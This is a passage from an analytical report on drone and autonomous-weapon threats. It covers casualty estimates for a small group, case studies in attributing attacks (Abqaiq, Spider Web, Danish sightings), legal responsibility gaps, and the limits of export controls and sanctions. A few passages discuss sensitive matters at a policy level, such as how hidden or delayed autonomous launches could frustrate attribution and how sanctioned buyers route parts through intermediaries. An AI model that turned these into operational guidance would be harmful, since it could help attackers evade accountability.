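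Police sometimes fail to notice even a conspicuous group. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had perhaps a billion dollars, worked with former Russian soldiers and looked for uranium in Australia, yet it still released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But its money did not make it competent. Kallenborn calls its biological weapons programme "laughable" and describes a member who fell into a vat of supposed botulinum toxin and climbed out unharmed. Buying a finished drone is much easier than making a toxin, so this failure is more relevant to groups that would have to build their own weapons.

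Another objection is that states already have deadlier weapons, so autonomous ones would add little. This is partly right for nuclear powers. Russell replies that states might be more willing to use swarms, because they leave buildings intact and a conflict could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing an obvious threshold. The objection does not apply to a small group, which has no nuclear weapons.

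In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a reply to Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues, Scharre says that the two sides agree on what is technically feasible but disagree about how politics and institutions will respond. He predicts that non-state groups will launch larger attacks with more autonomous drones, and eventually swarms, but probably not on a scale that would justify calling them weapons of mass destruction. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Scott similarly calls the film *Slaughterbots* "deliberately extreme" but accepts that terrorist use of autonomous weapons is a real threat.

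### The largest attacks so far

Scharre's prediction has held up so far. People chose the targets in nearly all the attacks below, so the attacks are a better test of the premises about supply and labour than of the one about software.

| Attacker | When | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian rebels | January 2018 | 13 drones in one attack |
| Islamic State | Battle of Mosul | More than 100 drone attacks in a month |
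| Houthis | 9 January 2024 | More than 20 drones and missiles |
| Iran | First 100 hours of the 2026 war | 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles |
| Russia | 11–17 May 2026 | 2,500 drones |

Russia said it stopped all 13 drones in Syria and that nobody was hurt. A rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. As of 2020, Kallenborn also knew of no attack by a true swarm.

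The Houthis had Iranian designs and controlled much of a country, so they are hardly a small group. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, the non-state force that has come closest to mass killing with drones, are not a small group either. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, but that total covers a whole year of attacks by both sides. Insurgents who buy their drones on the civilian market, such as those in Mali, attack far less often.

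Large attacks by states have also killed fewer people than their size might suggest. In the Iran war, Iran and its allies had launched about 95 missiles and drones by 7 April 2026 for every death in Israel, the Gulf states or the American forces. Strong defences explain much of this, and many of the weapons were aimed at buildings and equipment. Weapons designed to hunt people would surely kill more per launch, but nobody has data on how many more.

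The number of people needed per weapon is harder to establish. Russell has heard that a large military drone takes up to 15 people to operate, and an FPV drone needs only a pilot or two. The figure is higher if everyone else in the organisation is counted. Ukraine's specialist drone branch has 2.5 per cent of the country's military personnel, or about 22,500 people if the total is 900,000. It struck 305,700 targets in 11 months, a little over one per person per month. If 20 to 40 per cent of flights hit a target, that would mean three to six flights per person per month, or five to ten people for each drone flown per day.

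Many of those people must be doing jobs that autonomy would not remove, such as repairs and supply. A group planning a single attack could stockpile weapons first and would need fewer people per weapon than an army fighting every day. Light shows suggest how far the number of people per weapon could fall. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 two years later, and Russell describes displays of over 3,000 as routine by 2022. But these drones follow rehearsed routes through empty sky, and crews still have to charge, check and set out every one.

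### Labour, money and the share that get through

The table applies the formula to a group of 50 people with the film's $25 million. At an assumed $500 per weapon, the group could afford 50,000.

| People needed per weapon | Weapons launched | Deaths if 50% succeed | Deaths if 5% succeed | Deaths if 0.5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 250 | 25 | 2 or 3 |
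| 0.01 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 |

The results range from almost no deaths to 25,000 for the same group and budget. A defence that cuts the success rate to a tenth cancels out software that lets each person launch ten times as many weapons. Killing thousands requires both very little labour per weapon and a fairly high success rate.

Success rates in war are only a rough guide to how well a small group's attack on civilians would work. Choussat says that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets, and fewer than 10 per cent of Shaheds hit. Civilians have weaker defences than soldiers, which would raise the rate, but an inexperienced group using weapons that choose their own targets might do much worse than an army with trained pilots.

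Few small groups have $25 million. With $250,000, the group could afford only 500 weapons, or ten per person, so autonomy would stop helping once each person could launch that many. The group would kill 250 people if half its weapons succeeded and 25 if one in 20 did. Either would be a terrible attack, but terrorists have killed as many people with ordinary bombs and guns.

The bottom two rows require thousands of working weapons, which a small group could hardly build or buy in secret today. That would change if armies kept large stocks of autonomous weapons designed to kill people. If an army had a million of them and lost track of 0.5 per cent, 5,000 would be missing, and a group that got hold of them would not need the $25 million.

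## Do cheap drones make attacks harder to attribute?

Cheap drones make some attacks harder to attribute, though only partly because they are cheap. Investigators with wreckage can usually identify a drone's design, and often who made it. It is harder to establish who launched it, especially if several forces own the same model or the attackers hid the launch site. Without wreckage, investigators may not be able to tell whether there was a drone at all. Danish police spent nine months investigating the objects that closed Copenhagen Airport in September 2025 and could not confirm that they were drones. None of the drones discussed here is known to have chosen its own target, so the conclusions about autonomous weapons are partly guesswork.

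### How investigators trace an attack

A complete attribution identifies who designed the weapon, who made it and who launched it, and these can be parties in different countries. Russia, for example, could in principle give some of the Iranian-designed Geran-2s it makes to an armed group in another country.

Wreckage is the best evidence of a drone's design and maker. Investigators compare its shape, engine and circuit boards with those of known weapons, then ask component manufacturers who bought a part with a given serial number. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, does this in many wars, and UN officials do it to check compliance with arms restrictions. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2020) describes a successful trace of 15 optical weapon sights that the United States seized at sea near Yemen in February 2020. The country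 that made them confirmed that their serial numbers matched deliveries to Iran, and that the purchasing organisation of Iran's defence ministry had imported ten of them.

Good records are seldom available for the parts in cheap drones, because the maker of a mass-market motor may not know who finally bought it. A UN panel concluded that the Houthis built their drones in Yemen from commercial engines, propellers and other parts bought abroad (United Nations, 2021). A German engine in the wreckage of such a drone does not by itself identify who built or launched it.

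Investigators can sometimes identify a drone's maker from a rare design, even if the parts don't reveal it. Project Ploughshares' *How one-way attack drones challenge security norms in Ukraine* cites a count of more than 180 one-way attack drone designs in use or development. But successful designs spread, and the United States, Russia and Iran all now build versions of the Shahed-136. The political science site Good Authority argues that Iran has made it harder to verify who carried out a strike by ensuring that several armed groups in a region use drones like its own. An attacker could also deliberately use the other side's model. Downes, an expert quoted in Semafor's *Three expert theories on who launched drones over the Kremlin*, raised this possibility after drones appeared over the Kremlin in 2023.

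Radar can show where a drone came from, but small drones flying low are hard to detect and can change direction on the way. If the track is incomplete, investigators can still use the drone's range to narrow down the possible launch sites. A drone that can fly 20 kilometres must have taken off within an area of about 1,300 square kilometres. For a Shahed with a range of 2,000 kilometres, the area is more than 12 million square kilometres, larger than Europe.

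Radio signals can reveal the position of a pilot or a relay station, but neither a basic Shahed nor an autonomous weapon needs a control link. An autonomous weapon would carry a processor and recognition software, though, and investigators who recovered these might be able to trace them to a developer.

Governments may also have satellite images or intercepted messages, but they often keep these secret, so outsiders have to decide whether to trust what the governments say. Claims of responsibility are public but can be false. Investigators can test a claim by checking whether its details match the physical evidence.

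The cases below differ greatly in what investigators could establish.

| Case | Design | Maker | Who launched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abqaiq and Khurais, September 2019 | Delta-wing drones and cruise missiles | Iran, according to the UN | Disputed; probably not the Houthis | About four months to reject the Houthi claim, nearly nine to identify the maker |
| Spider Web, June 2025 | Modified FPV drones | Not in dispute | Ukraine's security service | Ukraine acknowledged it the same day |
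| Copenhagen Airport, September 2025 | Not confirmed as drones | Unknown | Unknown | Police closed the case after nine months |
| Danish military sites, autumn 2025 | Drones in several cases | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly nine months to confirm that there were drones |

### Abqaiq: a false claim and an unnamed launcher

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais and temporarily halved Saudi oil production. The Houthis said they had carried out the attack with ten drones. United Nations officials who visited the sites found too many points of impact for that, and their observations were consistent with the Saudi account of at least 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. The officials also did not know of the Houthis having drones of this type.

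Range was the strongest evidence against the Houthi claim. A separate UN panel that monitors sanctions on Yemen estimated that the drones could fly 540 to 900 kilometres and the missiles 700 to 800. It put Houthi territory 1,200 kilometres from Abqaiq and 1,000 from Khurais. RNZ (2020) reported that the weapons had also approached from the north, although Yemen lies to the south. According to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*, the panel concluded that the Houthis were "unlikely to be responsible", but said that several other attacks on Saudi Arabia were clearly theirs.

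Farzin Nadimi, an analyst at the Washington Institute, thinks the true distances were nearer 1,000 and 900 kilometres, which he says is still beyond "even the most optimistic" range estimates. He is not quite right about Khurais, which a drone with the panel's maximum range could just have reached in a straight line. But a drone from Yemen would have needed a long detour to arrive from the north, so the panel's conclusion still holds.

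Identifying the maker took longer. In December 2019 UN officials said they could not yet confirm that the weapons were Iranian, partly because some components seemed to be copies rather than the work of the companies first identified. By June 2020 they had enough evidence to conclude that the drones and missiles, or parts of them, were "of Iranian origin". In March 2018 a manufacturer had exported fuel sensors of the kind found in the missiles to its distributor in Iran. The missiles also had the same reference numbers and project labels as one that the United States had seized at sea. An ignition coil from a similar drone, used in an attack that May, had gone to Iran in 2016.

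None of these clues is conclusive alone. Iran told the UN that its government had no duty to monitor sales of the sensor, and someone could have re-exported it. But the sensors, coil, engines and labels are very unlikely to all point to Iran by coincidence. Dawn's *Arms used against Saudi Arabia were of ‘Iranian origin’, says UN* reports that Iran nonetheless rejected the finding.

The UN did not say who launched the weapons, and the panel had no mandate to do so. Nadimi lists an Iranian base across the Gulf, an Iranian island, a vessel and a site inside Saudi Arabia as possible launch points. Middle East Eye reported that the drones came from Iraq. Southern Iraq is more than 400 kilometres from Abqaiq, which is within the panel's range estimate but beyond Nadimi's estimate of 180 to 300 kilometres. Nadimi's estimate depends on the fuel consumption of an Iranian engine and appears to confuse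 kilograms of fuel with litres. Correcting that would, if anything, shorten the range. American data from one drone's wreckage placed it about 200 kilometres northwest of Abqaiq shortly before the strike. This fits a launch from Iraq but doesn't exclude one from Iran, because the drone could have changed course.

In February 2020 the American government said that Iran had attacked Saudi Arabia and that the panel's work reinforced this conclusion (*Media Note on the United Nations Yemen Panel of Experts Report*, 2020, reproduced by Iran Watch). But the panel had only weakened the case that the Houthis launched the attack, and had not found Iran responsible. Iran very probably had some part in it, since the weapons were Iranian and the Houthis probably did not launch them. The public evidence does not establish whether Iranian forces or an allied militia fired them.

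The same investigation would be harder today. A Shahed-136 could reach either plant from Yemen, even by a roundabout route, so investigators would lose their best reason to doubt the Houthis. The UN has since examined nine ballistic missiles, six cruise missiles and several drones from later Houthi attacks. According to the Crisis Group, the UN judged the missiles Iranian in origin but could not establish when the ballistic missiles had left Iran. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Illicit Arms Transfers Do Not Justify U.S. Snapback* explains that this date could determine whether a transfer broke the UN's rules.

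### Spider Web: hidden trucks and a true claim

On 1 June 2025, small drones flew out of trucks parked near Russian airbases and attacked strategic bombers. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) had set up a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, bought five trucks and hired drivers to carry ordinary cargo as cover. According to the SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*, the drones travelled inside wooden cabins with batteries and solar panels to keep them charged. After its agents had left Russia, the SSU opened the roofs remotely while its pilots waited at a control point.

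Russian investigators found the trucks quickly, because FPV drones have to start near their targets. The New Times' *In Russia, a 37-year-old native of Ukraine, who owned trucks transporting drones* (2025) reports that by the next day they had detained four drivers and declared the trucks' registered owner wanted. Finding the launch site did not lead them to the people in charge. The owner had reportedly gone to Kazakhstan several days earlier (Meduza, 2025). Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025) found that the five drivers believed they were delivering prefabricated houses. One died in an explosion, and the others face decades in prison.

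Ukraine claimed the operation the same day, which settled who had launched it. Its account also fits the other evidence. The SSU says it delivered 150 drones, while President Zelensky said 117 were used, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (2025). Mediazona found that one of the five trucks caught fire on its way to a fifth airbase. If the 150 drones were split evenly among the trucks, the other four carried 120, close to Zelensky's figure.

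If Ukraine had stayed silent, Russia would probably still have blamed it correctly, since few others had a motive to destroy Russian bombers. But outsiders would have had much weaker evidence: a missing truck owner from Donetsk, some drivers who knew nothing, and drones built from common parts. Russia could also have doubted whether Ukraine's leaders ordered the attack.

Attacks in this war often go unclaimed. The night before Spider Web, explosions brought down an overpass and a railway bridge in western Russia, and the overpass fell on a passenger train, killing seven people. Russian media blamed Ukrainian saboteurs, but Kyiv did not claim responsibility, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW (2025). Whoever was responsible, governments have more reason to claim an attack on bombers than one that kills passengers, so the attacks they claim are not representative of all the attacks they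 carry out.

*The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) uses the term "unclaimed coercion" for attacks meant to pressure an enemy without anyone publicly claiming them. It includes the Kremlin drones in a series of attacks that American officials attributed to Ukrainian government personnel. Downes told Semafor it was at least as likely that Russia had staged that incident. The disagreement shows that outsiders can infer little about who launched a small drone when both sides could have obtained one.

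### Denmark: drones, or something else

The day after Copenhagen Airport closed, police were confident that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over it, according to Associated Press' *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Officials had decided not to shoot at the drones because of the risk to passengers and aircraft, so there was no wreckage. Burke and Silk reported in *Denmark PM* (2025) that Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the "most serious attack" on Danish infrastructure so far, but she did not directly accuse anyone. Russia denied involvement.

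Danish police investigating the Copenhagen Airport shutdown interviewed witnesses, watched video and checked air and ship traffic data, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026). In June 2026 they announced that they had no suspects and could neither confirm nor rule out that drones were involved, as Jeppesen and Rasmussen reported in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). By then, eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had finished their own inquiries, and none of the eight could say with certainty that there had been illegal drones, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026).

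The Danish armed forces reached a different conclusion about their own sites. They received about 200 reports of objects in the air between 22 September and 6 October 2025, and concluded from soldiers' accounts and technical data that several were drones, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret konkluderer at der var droner i Danmark* (2026). The two findings are compatible because they concern mostly different places, and because police were looking for evidence to prosecute someone, while the armed forces were reviewing how well they had responded.

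The military review did not examine where the drones came from. Jørgenssen (2026), in *Eksperten krummede tæer over forsvarschefens antydninger*, describes the defence chief coming as close as possible to naming Russia without doing so. Suspecting Russia may be reasonable, but the review provides no evidence for it.

Some of the 200 reports were probably wrong. After an airport closes because of suspected drones, people watch the sky more closely and may mistake aircraft or stars for drones. The number of sightings is therefore a poor measure of the number of drones, and investigators waste time on false reports.

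Researchers whose report was described by TWZ found it "highly likely" that Russia was behind similar drone sightings over American bases in England. They considered the Orlan-10, a Russian military drone, but accepted that using one would risk exposure, and suggested that Russia may have used commercial drones to deny involvement. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because either a Russian military drone or a commercial one would be consistent with it.

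A report described by Unmanned Airspace found that unauthorised drone sightings correlated with the activity of Russia's shadow fleet, ships that conceal their ownership and sometimes switch off their tracking equipment. This would be good evidence if such ships were rarely nearby at other times. In busy waters, though, one may be within range on most days, so many sightings would coincide with its presence by chance. A recovered drone or a witness on board would be much more convincing.

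### How much does price matter?

Low prices make drone attacks harder to attribute mainly by increasing the number of owners. Suppose *n* forces own the type of drone used in an attack, and each is equally likely to be responsible. Investigators then find evidence, such as a partial flight track, that is 20 times as likely if one particular force launched the drone as if any other did. The probability that this force is responsible is now 20/(20 + *n* − 1), which falls as *n* grows.

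| Forces that own the drone | Probability that the main suspect launched it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 50 | 29% |

Attacks become harder to attribute as more actors own the weapon used. A flight track that nearly proves which of two owners launched a drone leaves real doubt when there are ten. The number of owners depends on exports and copying as well as price, and an attack with a cheap drone that only one army owned would be easy to attribute. The cruise missiles used at Abqaiq were far more sophisticated than an FPV drone, yet investigators had as much trouble establishing who launched them.

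Hidden launch sites also make attacks harder to attribute, whatever the weapon costs. A more expensive missile fired from a truck or an unmarked ship would raise many of the same doubts. But cheap weapons make the launch easier to hide, because attackers can afford to abandon them and whatever carried them.

Cheap weapons also allow more attacks than anyone can investigate thoroughly. The UN needed nearly nine months to identify the maker of the Abqaiq weapons. It could not give hundreds of attacks a year the same attention, so most would get a quick inspection or none.

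Attackers who use many drones leave more evidence. If each drone has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a readable flight computer, an attack with 25 drones has a 72 per cent chance of leaving at least one.

Autonomy could make hidden launches harder to trace. The Spider Web drones relied on communications links, and the drivers who had transported them were nearby at launch. An attacker could leave autonomous drones in a rented building, set to launch several weeks later. By then, witnesses might have forgotten the tenant and security cameras might have recorded over the footage. The targets might also have moved, so the attacker would risk missing them unless the drones could search for them.

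### Who is responsible for a machine's choice?

Proof of who made a weapon is not enough to hold the maker legally responsible for an attack. In 1988 an American frigate struck a mine in the Gulf, and the United States retaliated against Iranian oil platforms. Mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines. In its 2003 Oil Platforms judgment, the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iran and Iraq had both been laying mines. The same reasoning would apply to a Shahed drone in a region where several forces have them.

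A state that supplies drones to an armed group is not automatically responsible for each attack the group makes. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the Contra rebels. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control over the operations in which they occurred. Iran could therefore be legally responsible for giving drones to the Houthis without being responsible for every attack they make with them.

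If a state's own forces launch an autonomous weapon, the state is responsible for what the weapon does, even if software chose the target. The same is true of a mine that its soldiers laid. It is harder to decide whether any person has committed a crime.

Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to attack military trucks on a road, and it destroys an ambulance. If the officer knew that the software could not tell military trucks from ambulances, a court could treat the launch as an unlawful indiscriminate attack. If the officer ignored clear warnings from tests, a conviction would depend on whether the court accepts recklessness as enough. But if the software had passed careful tests and failed in a way nobody expected, perhaps nobody had the intent that most war crimes require. Some philosophers call this a "responsibility gap". Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by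 their subordinates, but this rule does not cover a drone's actions because a drone is not a subordinate who can commit a crime.

People still decide where to send an autonomous weapon, what it may attack and whether it is reliable enough to use, so the gap in responsibility is narrower than it sounds. But investigators would need records of those decisions, and the state that launched the weapon usually holds them. Wreckage, such as that of Russia's V2U drone, can seldom replace those records. A government could admit that the drone was its own but blame a malfunction for a deliberate attack on civilians, and outsiders would have little means of disproving it.

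## Can export controls slow their spread?

Export controls have done little to slow the spread of cheap drones, and they would probably do little better against autonomous ones. The strictest international rules cover only large drones, and the parts in small ones are on sale almost everywhere. Russia's output of Shahed-type drones rose roughly twentyfold between 2024 and early 2026, despite more sanctions than any other country faces. China could restrict supply far more than Western governments can, because drone makers on both sides of the war in Ukraine depend on its factories. People chose the targets for nearly all these drones, but autonomous drones would use much the same hardware, so the findings about parts should carry over. The conclusions about software are more speculative.

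### A threshold meant for nuclear weapons

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the main agreement on exports of missiles and long-range drones. The United States and six other countries created it in 1987, and it now aims to limit the spread of uncrewed systems that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its 35 members include Russia but not China or Iran. Membership is voluntary, and each government applies the common guidelines through its own laws.

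*U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains the regime's two categories. Category I covers drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members should almost always refuse to export these drones, and should never export factories for making them. Category II includes any other drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever its payload, and members can decide whether to export these case by case.

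The Shahed-136 has more than enough range for Category I but too small a payload. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* gives it a range of 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres and a payload of 20 to 50 kilograms, at most a tenth of the 500-kilogram Category I threshold. MTCR's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains that members are supposed to consider whether a drone could carry more by flying a shorter distance. But the whole Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, so it could not lift 500 kilograms over any distance. Even the 90-kilogram warhead on the version Russia unveiled in 2025, according to Army Technology, is far below the threshold. An FPV drone with a range of 20 kilometres is in neither category.

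A payload threshold makes more sense for nuclear weapons, which have a minimum weight and need to arrive only once, than for weapons that attackers launch in large numbers. Ten Shaheds cost about $350,000 and can together carry 500 kilograms of explosive, but the threshold applies to each drone separately.

Still, the payload threshold matters less than it seems. A stricter category would hardly have stopped Iran from sending the Shahed to Russia in 2022, because Iran was already ignoring the rules. A UN Security Council resolution restricted its trade in everything on the MTCR's list, including Category II drones, until October 2023. Conflict Armament Research points out that this covered the Shahed in its half of *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025), a report it wrote with the export-control specialist David Hayes.

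### Wassenaar and the American changes

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, so it applies to smaller drones than the MTCR does. The American rules for civilian drones follow the Wassenaar list and cover those that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also take off in gusts of 46 kilometres an hour (Federal Register, 2026). A short-range FPV drone can fall below both limits because, at 60 kilometres an hour, it needs only 20 minutes to fly 20 kilometres. A drone with a warhead is a military item and normally needs a licence, but Hayes notes that users often add the warhead just before launch.

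Both agreements work by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, by the Stockholm arms and conflict institute SIPRI, reports that Russia blocked several additions to the Wassenaar list. A growing number of states and the European Union then adopted the blocked controls themselves. American support has also weakened. SIPRI says the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

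The United States has loosened its own rules on drone exports. In 2020 it began treating some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. An official said the aim was to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Reuters (2025) reported that the change could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

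In January 2026 the Commerce Department also let companies export civilian drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It expected this and a related change to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

These changes have little direct effect on cheap weapons, because a Reaper costs millions of dollars and the January rule covers civilian drones going mostly to friendly countries. But they show how hard it is for one seller to limit exports alone. The Washington Institute argues that American restraint let China, Turkey and others take the market, and since 2021 Turkey has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones. However, the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could make it easier to justify loosening them for conventionally armed missiles.

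SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* concludes that existing agreements cover "only parts of the emerging threat spectrum" and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones. It also finds that one-way attack drones are becoming more like short-range missiles. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2020) considered limited membership the main weakness. The Shahed is evidence for that view, since neither the country that designed it nor the country that makes many of its parts belongs to the MTCR. Members could lower the payload threshold only with Russia's consent, and a much lower threshold would also cover many cargo and crop-spraying drones.

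### What investigators found in the wreckage

Governments that cannot stop the sale of finished drones can try to restrict the parts. Conflict Armament Research examined nearly 2,000 components from 20 Shahed-type drones recovered in Ukraine between 2022 and 2024. It identified the brand of more than 1,400, and all but 15 of these were foreign. Hayes adds that very few seemed to meet the MTCR's thresholds for controlled parts. Most were ordinary electronics that manufacturers could sell without a licence.

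Russia's newer jet-powered drones also depend on foreign parts. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, gives the number of foreign parts in two wrecks and their share in the older Geran-2.

| Drone | Foreign parts identified | American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2, by May 2026 | Not given | Not given | 65% |
| Geran-4, shot down in August 2026 | 98 | 76 (78%) | 10 (10%) |
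| Geran-5, shot down in September 2026 | 115 | 81 (70%) | 11 (10%) |

Many of these parts were new. Seven of the 12 in the Geran-4 with date markings were from 2026, and none was older than 2024, according to *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026). Some American-branded timing chips dated from March, about five months before Ukraine shot the drone down. Russia was therefore still buying Western parts in 2026, not just using up old stock.

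These counts are a poor guide to which parts matter most, because a cheap diode counts as much as a processor. A part's brand also does not show where it came from, since some parts are counterfeit and many Western companies manufacture in Asia. The large share of American parts in the jet drones may mean that Russia cannot replace them, or only that it has not yet tried. The Geran-2 once relied heavily on Western parts too, which suggests that Russia could replace many of those in the newer models.

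### What sanctions changed

Sanctions have mainly changed where Russia buys parts. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation equipment for Russian missiles, stopped buying from Europe immediately after the 2022 invasion and bought much more from a company in China. In many of the cases investigators traced, parts passed through China or Hong Kong, where it is easy to set up a company without an office. The investigators found no evidence that the authorities there knew about these deals.

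Russian output meanwhile rose sharply. Conflict Armament Research cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that Russia built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones at its Alabuga factory between January and August 2024, or about 19 a day. By January 2026, according to Ukraine's top commander, Russia was making 404 a day, about 21 times as many. The two figures may not cover the same models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

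Growth may have slowed since then. TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month* implies about 355 drones a day in August 2026, far below the 1,000 a day that Russia had planned. Sanctions might be one reason, but so might the switch to jet-powered models, which are harder to build.

Sanctions also raise costs, because buyers have to pay smugglers and middlemen. Suppose a $35,000 drone contains $5,000 of foreign electronics (an invented figure) and sanctions triple their price. The drone now costs $45,000, so a fixed budget buys 22 per cent fewer. If defenders stop 90 per cent, each drone that gets through costs the attacker $450,000 instead of $350,000. Without sanctions, defenders could cause the same increase by raising their interception rate from 90 to about 92 per cent. Sanctions would therefore help, but they would not end the attacks. A Chinese substitute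 limits how far the price can rise, because nobody would pay a smuggler more than the substitute costs.

Enforcement has been light. Since January 2025, the US Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). That total equals the price of 160 Shahed drones at $35,000 each.

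Russia's cruise missiles show that sanctions can also lead a country to make its own parts. In one Kh-69 missile recovered in August 2024, 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021 were Russian, but 94 per cent of those dated 2024 were. This is only one missile, however. Russia also makes far fewer missiles than drones, so its factories may be unable to supply parts for both.

### Why controls need a chokepoint

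Export controls work best at a chokepoint, a stage of production that few companies can perform and that buyers cannot avoid. A government can keep a buyer from building drones by cutting off one essential part, such as the engine or motor, but it has to block every seller of that part. If it has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each seller, independently of the others, its chance of cutting off supply is 90 per cent with one seller but about 12 per cent with 20.

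Large civilian markets make export controls harder to enforce. A country building 404 drones a day with 100 foreign electronic parts in each needs nearly 15 million parts a year. The semiconductor industry sells about a trillion devices a year, so the country would be buying about one in every 68,000. Makers of cheap parts rarely give them individual serial numbers, and a distributor who sells a few thousand voltage regulators has little reason to investigate the buyer. Yurchenko also reports that Ukraine recovered eight prepaid Lithuanian SIM cards from Russian drones, which can use the cards to send video and receive new instructions. No government could realistically license every sale of a prepaid SIM card.

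Distributors may be a better chokepoint than manufacturers. Conflict Armament Research sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts, and many of the resulting investigations led to a handful of large distributors. The G7 countries and the EU have published a list of 50 customs categories of goods that Russia's arms industry particularly needs, and it covers more than 90 per cent of the missile and drone parts that investigators checked against it. They ask companies to be careful with these goods, but the list does not itself ban anything.

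Hayes proposes requiring a licence for any drone-related item, even an unlisted one, if the exporter has reason to suspect a prohibited use. This would put more pressure on large distributors, which have a business to lose. It would have less effect on small trading companies that can close and reopen under another name, and none on parts from countries that did not adopt the rule.

### China's leverage

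China is the only country that might be able to cut off many drone makers at once. It makes most of the world's lithium batteries and most of the rare-earth magnets used in small motors. Ukraine's and Russia's FPV drones both rely on Chinese parts. Shumlianskyi reports that Chinese factories make the flight computers for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 specifically for Alabuga, and that both drones use a modem from a Shenzhen company. Some of the American chips reach Russia inside these computers. They can enter China as ordinary imports, and once they are installed, only China can stop them from reaching Russia.

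In September 2023 China began requiring licences to export certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and banned exports of civilian drones for military use. Chinese parts have still reached both the Russian and Ukrainian armies. Enforcement can be strict when it suits Beijing. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, a large American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan, and Skydio had to ration batteries. China has used its controls on critical minerals in a similar way, and SIPRI notes that China has also learned from them which foreign companies depend on its products.

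American law already bars many Chinese parts from military drones, so American drone makers offer a rough test of what losing those parts would do. Their FPV drones cost several times as much as Ukrainian ones, though partly for other reasons, and a shortage of permitted parts delayed deliveries to the Pentagon by months. The comparison suggests a Chinese embargo would make drones much more expensive and scarce for a few years, while other countries built factories, but would not stop production permanently. China would also have to deal with middlemen in third countries, as Western governments do now.

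### Jet engines, thermal cameras and processors

Small jet engines are the most promising target for export controls because they are scarcer than batteries and ordinary chips. Russia launched about 160 jet-powered drones a day in late November 2026, a rate that would require about 58,000 engines a year. Model-aircraft hobbyists surely buy far fewer, so a company that received orders on this scale would know they were not for hobbyists. But the suppliers are Chinese, and Russia is reducing its dependence on finished engines. According to Shumlianskyi, Alabuga now assembles engines from Chinese parts. Fuel pumps and filters are harder to control than complete engines because they have more civilian uses. Even a successful embargo might only push Russia back to the slower, piston-engined Geran-2.

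Thermal cameras are harder to replace, since ordinary cameras work poorly at night. They also have many civilian buyers, including firefighters, hunters and building inspectors. A drone without a thermal camera could still attack in daylight or fly to fixed coordinates, as basic Shaheds do. Losing thermal cameras would matter more for an autonomous weapon that has to find vehicles or people at night, so controls on them would restrict autonomous weapons more than basic Shaheds.

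Processors are a chokepoint only for the most demanding software. The TFL-1 guidance module costs $50 to $100 including its computer, so terminal guidance does not need a rare chip. Searching for targets takes more computing power, but Nvidia sells small robotics computers to students and hobbyists for a few hundred dollars. TechRadar reports that Ukraine has found Nvidia parts in Russian weapons. American controls on AI focus on data-centre chips, which are very different from these products.

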